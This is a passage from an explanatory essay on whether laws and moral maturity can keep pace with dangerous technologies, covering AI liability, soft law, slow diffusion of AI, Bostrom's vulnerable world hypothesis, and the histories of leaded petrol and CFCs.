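A bolder reply is that the law is mostly ready for new technology. General rules on negligence, fraud, contracts and property apply to new machines without mentioning them. In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), Dickinson argues that people should worry less about what the future will do to the law and more about the harm new laws could do to the future. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate in haste. When lifts were new, Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York banned women from operating lifts before seven in the morning.

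Dickinson argues that libel by chatbot does not need a new law. In 1983 an American court considered a telephone directory that had printed a garage's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Nobody had meant to insult the garage, but a publisher can be liable for a careless error whether a person or a machine makes it. A chatbot's maker could likewise be liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the company kept publishing it after being told of the error.

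He admits that self-driving cars are harder. If a car swerves to avoid something that isn't there, investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the code, the training data or the interaction between systems. Courts could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, as they already do for some defective products. They could also presume carelessness and let the manufacturer try to disprove it. An English court did this in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a passer-by.

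Dickinson reports a third option, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines doing the same task. In an invented example, human drivers cover 90 per cent of the miles and injure ten people per hundred million miles, while driverless cars cover the rest and injure two. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 9.2, so a car that injures five passes the test. If driverless cars later cover 90 per cent of the miles, the average falls to 2.8 and the same car fails. A fixed rule could therefore become stricter as technology improves, without any action by a legislature.

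Dickinson objects to special statutes mainly because legislators don't know enough to write them well and large companies will help to write them. When Mississippi required social networks to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, while bigger rivals could afford to comply. Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, gives a more moderate version of the reply in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*. He also thinks AI doesn't need an entirely new policy vocabulary, but he wants policymakers to establish incentives, safeguards and ways of holding people accountable.

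American railway history is a good argument against relying on old law. The accepted-risk rule Ogburn describes dates in America from an 1842 railway case, in which the court thought workers were best placed to prevent accidents. New safety equipment later made the companies better placed, but the rule gave them little reason to install it. Bennett Moses reports that in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars, about 17 per cent, had train brakes. Judges had made the outdated rule, and Congress corrected it in 1893 with a statute aimed at one technology, which made safety equipment compulsory.

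Liability also works badly when the harm is very large. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*, then its expected cost is at most

*p* × min(*H*, *A*).

A company with $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion of damage would bear no more than a tenth of the expected loss, so it has too little reason to be careful. Someone who uses AI to release a virus might have almost no assets and might never be identified. Dickinson's approach works best for common, moderate, traceable harms, which probably make up most of what goes wrong with AI in an ordinary year, and worst for the rare catastrophes that the joined argument is about.

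### Faster tools

Governments that want special rules for AI can choose kinds of rules that are quicker to make or easier to change. *Soft law* consists of standards, codes and guidelines that create expectations but that courts cannot directly enforce. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tries out a product with real customers while a regulator watches and relaxes certain rules. An *expiry clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. *Adaptive licensing* permits limited use at first and broader use as evidence accumulates.

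Gary Marchant, whose account of the pacing problem compared exponential technology with slowing legislatures, supports soft law mainly because he thinks ordinary regulation will arrive too late. An industry group or standards body can revise a code in months, and the code can apply across borders. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who champions what he calls "permissionless innovation", prefers soft law because it restricts developers less. He thinks developers should usually be free to experiment unless someone can show serious harm, and that many of the rules governments are too slow to make would be mistakes even if they arrived in time.

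The difference affects what each would do when a code fails. Marchant has looked for ways to enforce soft law indirectly, for example through insurers who refuse to cover companies that ignore it. He needs indirect methods because few programmes include their own. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez surveyed 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that fewer than a third mentioned any means of enforcement.

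Critics reply that soft law works least well where it matters most. Manufacturers follow voluntary Wi-Fi standards because a device that can't connect to other devices won't sell, but a company can sometimes gain by breaking a safety standard. Suppose that breaking a voluntary testing code would let a company launch a model before its rival, and that launching first is worth $10 billion while the lost reputation costs $1 billion. The company would gain $9 billion by breaking the code, and its rival has the same incentive. That incentive grows with the prize unless the penalty grows too. The same problem applies to AI companies' own safety commitments.

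The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks a public promise, because the promise may have deceived its customers. That gives a voluntary code some force. But the commission would be punishing the company for deceiving customers, not for doing something dangerous, so a company can protect itself by promising less.

Legislators can renew a law despite its expiry clause. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline forced a debate, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

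California's regulation of driverless taxis is a better argument for faster regulatory tools. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to charge passengers. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise struck a woman whom another car had already hit, and dragged her about six metres. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Regulators could act quickly because the cars already needed permits. Adaptive licensing needs legislators to create a licensing authority first, and it works only if the product cannot be used secretly.

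### Diffusion and the speed of technology

The replies so far are mostly about making institutions faster or better. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions also largely determine how fast technology changes the world. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control and that its effects will probably unfold over decades. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

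They separate three processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as a better language model. *Application* turns a method into a product that reliably does a particular job. *Diffusion* spreads the product through society as people learn to use it, reorganise their work around it and change the rules. Invention can be very fast while diffusion is slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

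Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals adopted, based on its developer's tests, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital system. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators more cautious. On this view, even after a new model is released, it has power over hospitals only if people choose to let it make decisions.

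American firms appear to be adopting AI much more slowly than the models are improving. The US Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of firms were using AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. This means the number of firms using AI for every 100 that weren't rose from about 22 to 28. If that ratio keeps growing at the same rate, half of all firms will use AI in late 2029 and 90 per cent in about 2035. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled in the eight months between the surveys.

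This supports the claim about diffusion, but the survey counts a corner shop and a multinational bank as one firm each. It also doesn't measure how much firms use AI or what they trust it to do. A few large firms could hand over a lot of important work to AI and barely change the percentage.

Individuals have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to such figures by distinguishing the number of users from the amount of use. They cited a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Their argument is good on productivity but weaker on safety, because people ask chatbots about medicines and suicidal thoughts without waiting for a hospital to approve the product.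 Some dangerous uses therefore spread as quickly as the apps do.

Slow diffusion, like slow regulation, doesn't hold back a criminal gang. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside the company has seen it, as METR found at Anthropic. Armed forces are cautious about unreliable weapons but may become less so if they think a rival is ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, preparing society to limit damage and recover from it whatever the source. To stop AI-written scam emails, for example, they would improve email filters instead of restricting every model that can write an email. They oppose policies that rely on keeping powerful models in a few hands, because the defence would fail if one model leaked. Their approach is sensible when society can survive early failures and learn from them, but it is less reassuring about an engineered virus that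 spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

Later statements by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, narrow the disagreement. In September 2025 they wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built AI that broadly matched human abilities, and that building and deploying such a system soon would make AI abnormal. They also agreed that governments should watch for secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI. They still disagree, mostly about whether such systems are near and how quickly the systems would gain power. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore a strong argument about AI as people use it today, but it doesn't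 establish that the next generation will spread in the same way.

### Competition and the order of inventions

All these replies assume that societies can choose what to do with technology. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along its own path and forces society to follow. Many historians and sociologists reject it because detailed studies show people arguing about designs, abandoning some and changing others. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe accepts that people have these choices but argues that the choices can disappear on a larger scale.

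His mechanism is selection through military and economic competition. Suppose some states adopt a technology that makes them richer or better armed, while others refuse it because they dislike its effects on society. The adopters can conquer or outgrow the others, and frightened neighbours may copy them. Eventually, most surviving states have the technology, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

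Japan is a common example. It made guns in large numbers in the sixteenth century, but did little to improve them for about two centuries after that, while the Tokugawa shoguns ruled in peace from the early seventeenth century and no powerful rival threatened the country. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate fell 15 years later, and the new government built a modern army and navy.

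Selection can be slow when the advantage is small. Suppose states that reject a technology begin with nine times as much production as those that adopt it. If the adopters grow two percentage points faster each year, they need about 110 years to catch up. In an industrial explosion like Binder's, the gap could close much sooner. If the adopters' production doubled every year and the others' every two years, the adopters would catch up in just over six years. That would leave less time to negotiate a way out, so competition could become more deterministic just as machines started to replace workers.

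But Dafoe's mechanism is weaker when a technology gives little military or economic advantage, or when rivals can check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. And when a technology is useful in several forms, some safer than others, competition doesn't determine which one is adopted. ICDS's *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025) introduces the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who rejects the idea that societies must accept technological change as inevitable and adjust to it. Tech Policy Press' *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* describes his alternative, in which legal scholars first take stock of a society's values and then ask how to shape technology to fit them. That seems workable for the design of a hospital chatbot, but it is harder to apply to a weapon that a rival is determined to build.

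Even where competition makes an invention very likely, people may be able to change which technologies arrive before it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of *differential technological development*, proposing to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. If a dangerous tool will arrive in four years and the defence against it in five, people will be unprotected for a year. Bringing the defence forward by two years, or delaying the tool by two years, would put the defence first without anyone having to prevent the tool forever.

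Dafoe himself co-wrote a 2022 paper in favour of this approach. This is consistent with his account of determinism, because competition may determine the eventual outcome but leave some freedom in how it is reached. The paper also recommends safer substitutes, which can remove the reason for using a dangerous technology.

Money can change the timing. In 2020 governments paid companies to make Covid vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked, and Britain authorised the first fully tested one less than 11 months after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. But governments already knew what the threat was. Before a threat appears, they face Collingridge's dilemma again, because they have to predict which inventions will be dangerous and which defences will work. Some inventions also help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps defenders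 repair them and attackers exploit them, so the result depends on who gets access first and how quickly defenders install the repairs.

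## Why moral and social maturity might be harder to reach than technical power

The premise that people adapt more slowly than machines applies to values as well as laws, and two British writers famously argued about values in the 1920s. In *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, a paper read to a Cambridge society, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) considered the objection that man armed with science "is like a baby armed with a box of matches". He replied, roughly, that people learn from the harm it causes. He noted that idealists had called for an end to war for centuries with little effect, but that governments set up the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, after chemists and engineers had made war far more destructive. Haldane concluded that applied science tends to magnify injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and put an end to them.

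He thought it might take another world war or two to convince the majority, and that such a war might delay world government by a couple of thousand years. He called that delay negligible to a student of geology.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that science helps people get what they already want without making them want better things. Dogs overeat when they can because they inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is hard to find. People likewise inherited a taste for power and rivalry, and industry has given them the means to fight far too much.

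Russell worried more about collective passions than private ones. Railways and telegraphs let leaders organise whole nations, but organisation mostly stopped at the border. He thought this was because powerful people enjoyed rivalry more than money. He compared this to football, where two teams could score many more goals by cooperating, but nobody would want to play.

Later events partly supported both Russell and Haldane. The League failed to prevent the Second World War, as Russell would have expected. But after that war governments founded the United Nations, and France and Germany, which had fought three wars in 70 years, have been at peace for 80. Haldane's mechanism seems real, but it needs a disaster bad enough to change people's minds and mild enough to leave them able to act on the lesson. Some of the catastrophes in the joined argument would be too severe for that.

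### Guardini and the popes

Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and theologian, gave Russell's worry a religious form. The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age* dates his two main works on the subject to 1950 and 1951. In a passage that Oasis Center reprints, he writes that people use power ever more fully but hide it behind words such as "utility" and "progress", so they never develop an ethic for using it. He thought the anonymous business corporation was the clearest example. The remedy in *Das Ende der Neuzeit* (Guardini, 1950) is a change of character, starting with a serious search for truth and the courage to resist public opinion.

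According to Catholic News Agency, Pope Francis began a doctorate on Guardini before he became pope but never finished it. Francis (2015) quotes Guardini's view that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well" in *Laudato si*, a letter to the whole Church about the environment. He adds that it is extremely risky for a small part of humanity to hold so much power. He thinks people can still change the outcome because they are free to limit and direct technology, and he asks them to slow down.

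As evidence, Francis mentions nuclear bombs and the technology that totalitarian regimes used to kill millions. These are serious examples, but he doesn't weigh them against the end of most colonial empires and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which came in the same century. People who have not been trained to use power well might also still learn to.

The Holy See's emphasis has changed since then. Francis warned that where a culture is corrupt, people will see laws as arbitrary obstacles, which suggests that values have to improve first, although he also asked for stronger international institutions. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, likewise opens with an appeal to wisdom. But the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that in October Pope Leo XIV told a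 meeting of AI experts that the ethical principles are already known. He said that international institutions to put them into practice, with independent oversight and remedies for harm, are missing.

If Leo is right, a lack of moral knowledge isn't what slows moral and social maturity. But people agree more easily on vague principles. Leo also said that nobody should delegate life-or-death decisions to machines, and governments developing autonomous weapons either reject that principle or interpret it differently.

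Neither Russell nor Guardini explains in much detail why morals would improve more slowly than techniques. There are four main arguments that they do, and each could fail without affecting the others.

### Techniques accumulate, but people start again

One argument is that technical power builds up across generations, while character has to form anew in each person. People can use a technique without repeating the work of discovering it, just as they can turn on a light without understanding electromagnetism. But every child has to learn patience and fairness from the beginning, which takes perhaps 20 years.

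But norms accumulate, as mathematics does, even though children are born knowing neither. A child today can learn that slavery is wrong without repeating the long campaign that persuaded earlier generations. Institutions also let people benefit from virtues they don't have. A fair court can protect a defendant from an angry crowd even if nobody in the crowd is fair, although the judge has to be reasonably honest.

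Some evidence suggests that restraint has accumulated. Historians estimate that the homicide rate in England fell from around 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 today. Unless better policing and medicine explain the whole decline, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that character always starts from the same point. But it doesn't refute Russell, because a country with a low homicide rate can still bomb a city.

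The argument works better if it says that people lose norms more easily than techniques. Suppose each generation adds 10 units to a stock of norms and fails to pass on a share *d* of what it inherited. The stock stops growing when the loss equals the addition, at

*S* = 10/*d*.

If *d* is one fifth, the stock never exceeds 50 units, however many generations contribute. If *d* is close to zero, as it may be for techniques that people have written down and use every day, the stock can grow for a very long time. In an extreme case, Germany in 1933 lost most of its protections against arbitrary arrest within months but kept its knowledge of chemistry. Nobody has measured *d* for norms in general, and some norms, such as the rejection of human sacrifice, seem to last very well.

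### Harm is easier than help

The best-known recent version of this worry is in *Unfit for the Future*, a 2012 book by the philosophers Ingvar Persson and Julian Savulescu.

1. It is usually easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent.
2. Technology increases what a few people can do, so a small group may now be able to harm millions.
3. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple weapons, and they favour the near future and people who are close, familiar and few.

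Therefore human moral psychology is unfit for the power that people now have.

Killing people is easier than saving them, because a living body needs thousands of things to go right and an attacker has to disrupt only one of them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians in the next minute, but few will ever get the chance to save as many lives.

The third premise explains why people give generously to one child in a photograph and much less to a thousand children in a table of figures. People also tend to feel less responsible for what they allow, or for what they do along with millions of others, than for what they do on their own. A person who drives to work, for example, doesn't feel guilty of changing the climate. Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracy will solve this, because voters have the same feelings.

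The eradication of smallpox is a partial counterexample to the first premise. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had wiped it out by 1980, so a technique can help on as large a scale as any weapon can harm. But eradication required health workers in dozens of countries to cooperate for years, whereas one laboratory might be enough to release a virus. Helping and harming seem to differ mostly in how many people have to cooperate.

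Persson and Savulescu's remedy, moral enhancement, has attracted more criticism than their diagnosis. They want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair, as a supplement to moral education. In a 2008 paper, they argued that if safe methods existed, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory.

The philosopher John Harris objected to moral enhancement on the grounds that people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind person who would never commit a murder is still free. The practical objections are harder to answer. The hormone oxytocin once looked like a promising moral enhancer because some experiments linked it to trust. But in a 2011 study it made Dutch men favour other Dutch people over foreigners, which is the kind of bias that Persson and Savulescu want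 to reduce. Other researchers have since questioned many of the findings about oxytocin's effects on both trust and bias.

Another difficulty is that the most dangerous people might refuse treatment. Suppose a treatment halved each person's chance of misusing a dangerous technology, and nine people in ten took it. The expected number of misuses would fall by 45 per cent if the dangerous people were as willing as everyone else to take it, but would hardly fall if they all refused.

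Russell had already seen that somebody would have to administer the treatment. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would rather win titles and fortunes by injecting recruits with ferocity. He also expected governments to use such methods to make the poor obedient. Haldane was more hopeful and thought selective breeding might one day make human character change as quickly as institutions do. Russell expected ordinary officials to run any such programme and to breed the kind of people officials like.

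Russell's paradox is slightly overstated. People often want to be better than they are, as when someone with a violent temper looks for help, so a person with a little benevolence might well choose to have more. But this is least likely among the most dangerous people.

### One group can act, but everyone has to hold back

The third argument is that if several groups can build a dangerous technology, any one of them can release it, so preventing its use requires restraint from all of them. This argument doesn't assume that people are wicked.

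Suppose each group has a 1 per cent chance of misusing the technology over some period, independently of the others. By the same formula as for individual attackers, the chance that at least one of *n* groups does so is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If each group with access to a dangerous technology independently has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five groups, passes 50 per cent at 69, and reaches about 99 per cent with 500. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent with 500 groups, each group's chance of misuse would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

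Well-meaning groups have a similar problem, which Bostrom and two colleagues called the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If ten such groups independently assess an unsafe experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

Real groups are seldom independent. They hire people from the same universities, copy one another's methods and follow the same laws, so they tend to be careful or careless together. Suppose shared conditions make every group's risk either 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, with equal probability, so that the average is still 1 per cent. With five groups, the chance that at least one misuses the technology is still about 5 per cent. With 500, it is about 70 per cent rather than the 99 per cent for independent groups, because when each group's risk is 0.1 per cent, there is a 61 per cent chance that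 none of them misuses it.

A fixed 1 per cent is doubtful too. Groups may cut more corners when they have more rivals, which would raise the figure as *n* grows. The first groups to master a difficult technology tend to be large organisations with something to lose, and later ones may be less careful. The figure could also fall, since a minor accident can frighten everyone into taking precautions, and groups that watch each other may catch mistakes. The calculation is therefore poor evidence of the total risk.

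Universal agreement is also rarely necessary. If a technology depends on an ingredient that few people can make, controlling that ingredient may be enough. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce. A dangerous program that runs on an ordinary laptop would have no such ingredient to control.

### Machines fail visibly

Engineers usually find out when they are wrong. A badly designed bridge visibly sags or falls, and the next designer does better. People with bad values may get no such signal. A slave owner's plantation could make money for decades, and he had good reason to ignore the people who could have told him what was wrong with it. If improvement depends on noticing mistakes, techniques should improve faster than values.

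There are exceptions in both directions. Leaded petrol was a technical success that poisoned people from the 1920s until 2021, when the last country stopped selling it for cars. And the victims of bad values do complain, strike and revolt, which is part of what Haldane meant when he wrote that science makes injustices intolerable.

The effect of a complaint depends on whether the people in charge have to listen. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report hunger early and governments want to be re-elected. Some cases are disputed, but if he is broadly right, institutions can help people detect moral failures early, as strain gauges help engineers detect stress in a bridge.

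Learning from mistakes works for harms that happen often or develop slowly. It doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal, so for the largest dangers people have to rely on near misses, experiments and theory. The same is true of machines, but engineers can test a new bridge with a heavy load before they open it, while nobody can test a society's restraint by releasing a pandemic virus.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

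In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combines several of these arguments. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

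Nick Bostrom's main thought experiment in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and large factories, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists did the research. Suppose it had turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and electricity, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

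The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no world body can reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that for any destructive act, as Bostrom puts it, "some residual fraction" would choose to do it.

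He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation would happen | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has an enormous hidden danger, and people use it without knowing | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states can cause mass destruction and have strong reasons to | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
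| 2b | Very many people have reasons to do slight damage, which adds up | A climate much more sensitive to greenhouse gases |

The types require different kinds of maturity. Better average morals would do little against easy nukes. If one in ten million of the world's roughly eight billion people wanted to destroy a city, there would be 800 such people, and making everyone else kinder would not change that number. In Type 2b, nobody needs to be malicious, but people lack a way to make and enforce an agreement. Type 0 is a failure of foresight that could happen even if everyone had good morals.

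For Type 1, Bostrom considers what sufficient policing would involve. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to examine. For Type 2, he looks to much stronger global governance. He says that stabilising a vulnerable world would take these measures and that they could make tyranny worse, but he doesn't claim to know that the world is vulnerable.

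One problem with the hypothesis is that almost nothing could refute it. It gives no date or probability, so however many harmless inventions people make, the next might be the black ball. The good record so far isn't strong evidence against it either, because if the record were much worse, nobody would be around to discuss it. The silence of the sky does not settle the question, because it could mean either that technological civilisations destroy themselves, as some people infer, or that there have never been any others. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a passage in which Sagan, who hoped that humanity would survive its technological adolescence, calls such despair "quite premature".

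The urn may also be a misleading picture because inventions, unlike balls, affect one another. A deadly virus is much more dangerous in a world without vaccines, so whether an invention is a black ball depends on what people have already invented. Developing defences first, as Bostrom himself proposes, could therefore help.

Critics have focused on the surveillance. Even very good software would mostly flag innocent people. If it caught all 800 would-be attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or 10,000 for each attacker. The officers could not investigate them all thoroughly, and harassing them might create new enemies. The people running the system would also have more power over others than any government has ever had, and it might be impossible to remove them. A permanent world tyranny could be about as bad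 as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

The amount of surveillance needed to guard against a Type 1 technology depends on its ingredients. Easy nukes are frightening partly because Bostrom chose ingredients that everybody has, such as glass and wire, so watching everyone may be the only defence. If attackers needed made-to-order DNA instead, screening the orders would affect very few people.

### Whether morals can keep up

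Persson and Savulescu argue that humans inherited narrow sympathies that are hard to change without altering biology. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply that evolution left humans capable of both narrow and inclusive morality, and that the environment largely determines which one develops. People who face disease, scarcity and violent neighbours tend to distrust outsiders, while people who feel safe and prosperous are freer to care about strangers, and many do. Buchanan and Powell cite the abolition of slavery, the extension of rights to women and laws against cruelty to animals as evidence that people can care about more than their own tribe.

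On this theory, technology can cause moral progress, since vaccines and good harvests make people safer. The theory also implies that moral progress can reverse. If machines took most people's jobs and governments did little to help, we would expect people to care less about foreigners. This is in some tension with Haldane's theory, because he expected people to learn from catastrophe, whereas Buchanan and Powell's account suggests that catastrophe would frighten them into narrower loyalties. Both the League of Nations and fascism followed the First World War, so each theory may be partly right.

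Moral progress can also be very slow. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish it, did so in 1888. But some values change faster. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, and 70 per cent did in 2021. That is quick even by the standards of technology, though most people had to give up very little. Restraint over a powerful technology is more like the abolition of slavery, which required slave owners to give up a source of wealth.

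Other philosophers study how technology changes morals. Tsjalling Swierstra, who calls this *technomoral change*, uses the contraceptive pill as an example. The pill made it much easier to have sex without pregnancy, which weakened one of the main reasons people had given for condemning sex before marriage. In a 2023 paper, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra classified the ways technology can change morals. For example, it can give people new options, make a decision easier or harder, or change what people expect of one another or how they see a situation.

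The respirator is a well-documented case. Until the 1950s, doctors seldom had to ask which organ's failure counted as death, because when a person's brain stopped working, breathing and heartbeat soon stopped as well. Respirators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains would never work again, and someone had to decide whether switching off the machine would kill them. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. A version of this was included in an American model law in 1981, and most states followed. Japan accepted brain death for transplants only in 1997, and New Jersey still lets families reject it on religious grounds.

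A basic moral concept therefore changed within about 30 years of the machine that unsettled it. The change may not have been an improvement. The Harvard committee openly gave practical reasons for it, including the burden on families and hospitals and the difficulty of obtaining organs, and some critics think the committee redefined death for convenience. The delay also did little harm to anyone except the patients, families and doctors involved, whereas if values took 30 years to adjust to a weapon, they might adjust too late.

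Haldane had made a related argument that most virtues are a matter of degree, so an increase in human power can make a good action bad. Accepting an epidemic patiently was a religious virtue when nobody could stop it, but became a punishable offence once people understood hygiene. If he is right, nobody can become mature once and for all, because every new power changes what counts as responsible behaviour.

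### Measuring maturity, and asking whose it is

Survival is weak evidence of moral and social maturity. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent each year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one. Observing 80 years without nuclear war should therefore little more than double the odds that the world was perfectly safe rather than running that risk.

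Investigators can measure some parts of maturity before a disaster, as the MIT researchers did when they tested DNA companies. Investigators can also time how long a government takes to fix a hazard it knows about, or check whether an inspector has the legal power to stop a project and has ever used it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which gives the authorities a chance to correct problems before a crash. These measures cover restraint and correction fairly well but are less useful for foresight, because people cannot write a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

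Values are harder to measure than technical power because the people measuring them have values too. Russell saw how officials might abuse eugenics, but in the same essay he called the sterilisation of people he considered "imbeciles" a most desirable object. Many educated people agreed. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people over the century. Experts measuring a society's moral maturity in the 1920s might well have counted such a policy in its favour. That is a reason to give more weight to whether a society can discover and correct its mistakes than to whether it shares the experts' opinions.

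Humanity doesn't hold power as a single person does. Pope Francis asked in whose hands all this power lies, and the answer matters because a country can have thoughtful citizens but a reckless president, or many careful laboratories and one careless one.

Calling other people immature can also be a way of taking power from them. Russell thought the only solid hope was for one group, perhaps the United States, to dominate the world and gradually turn its rule into an orderly world government. The League of Nations, in which Haldane saw the beginnings of moral progress, placed former German and Ottoman territories under the control of Britain, France and other powers. The governments that wrote its Covenant had just fought the First World War, yet they justified this control by describing the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world.

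## How institutions have handled dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to AI

One way to judge whether people can correct their mistakes is to look at how they have handled dangerous technologies. The main questions are when people recognised the danger, when effective limits arrived, what made those limits work and how much harm was done before then. The answers vary a great deal, even for two products by the same inventor.

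### Two inventions by Thomas Midgley

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. By 1930 he had helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, which until then had often used poisonous or flammable gases. Countries took about a century to eliminate lead from petrol for cars worldwide, but governments agreed to limit CFCs just 13 years after the first scientific warning.

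Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when companies began adding it to gasoline. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the new additive. The main seller suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. A committee then examined drivers and garage workers for several months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, the companies that made and sold the additive paid for most of the research on it, and their leading scientist maintained that people had always had a harmless amount of lead in their bodies. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

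American regulators started to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to cut smog. A national survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, as the lead in petrol fell. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then several generations of children had breathed lead, which damages the developing brain.

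The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974. They calculated that sunlight high in the atmosphere would break the gases apart and free chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone protects living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries soon banned most spray cans that used CFCs, but world production recovered as other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

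Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty originally required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs over about a decade. As the evidence improved, members tightened the schedule until it required a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Members also restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch.

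The damage lasts much longer than the production. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so the share of any release that remains after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/100).

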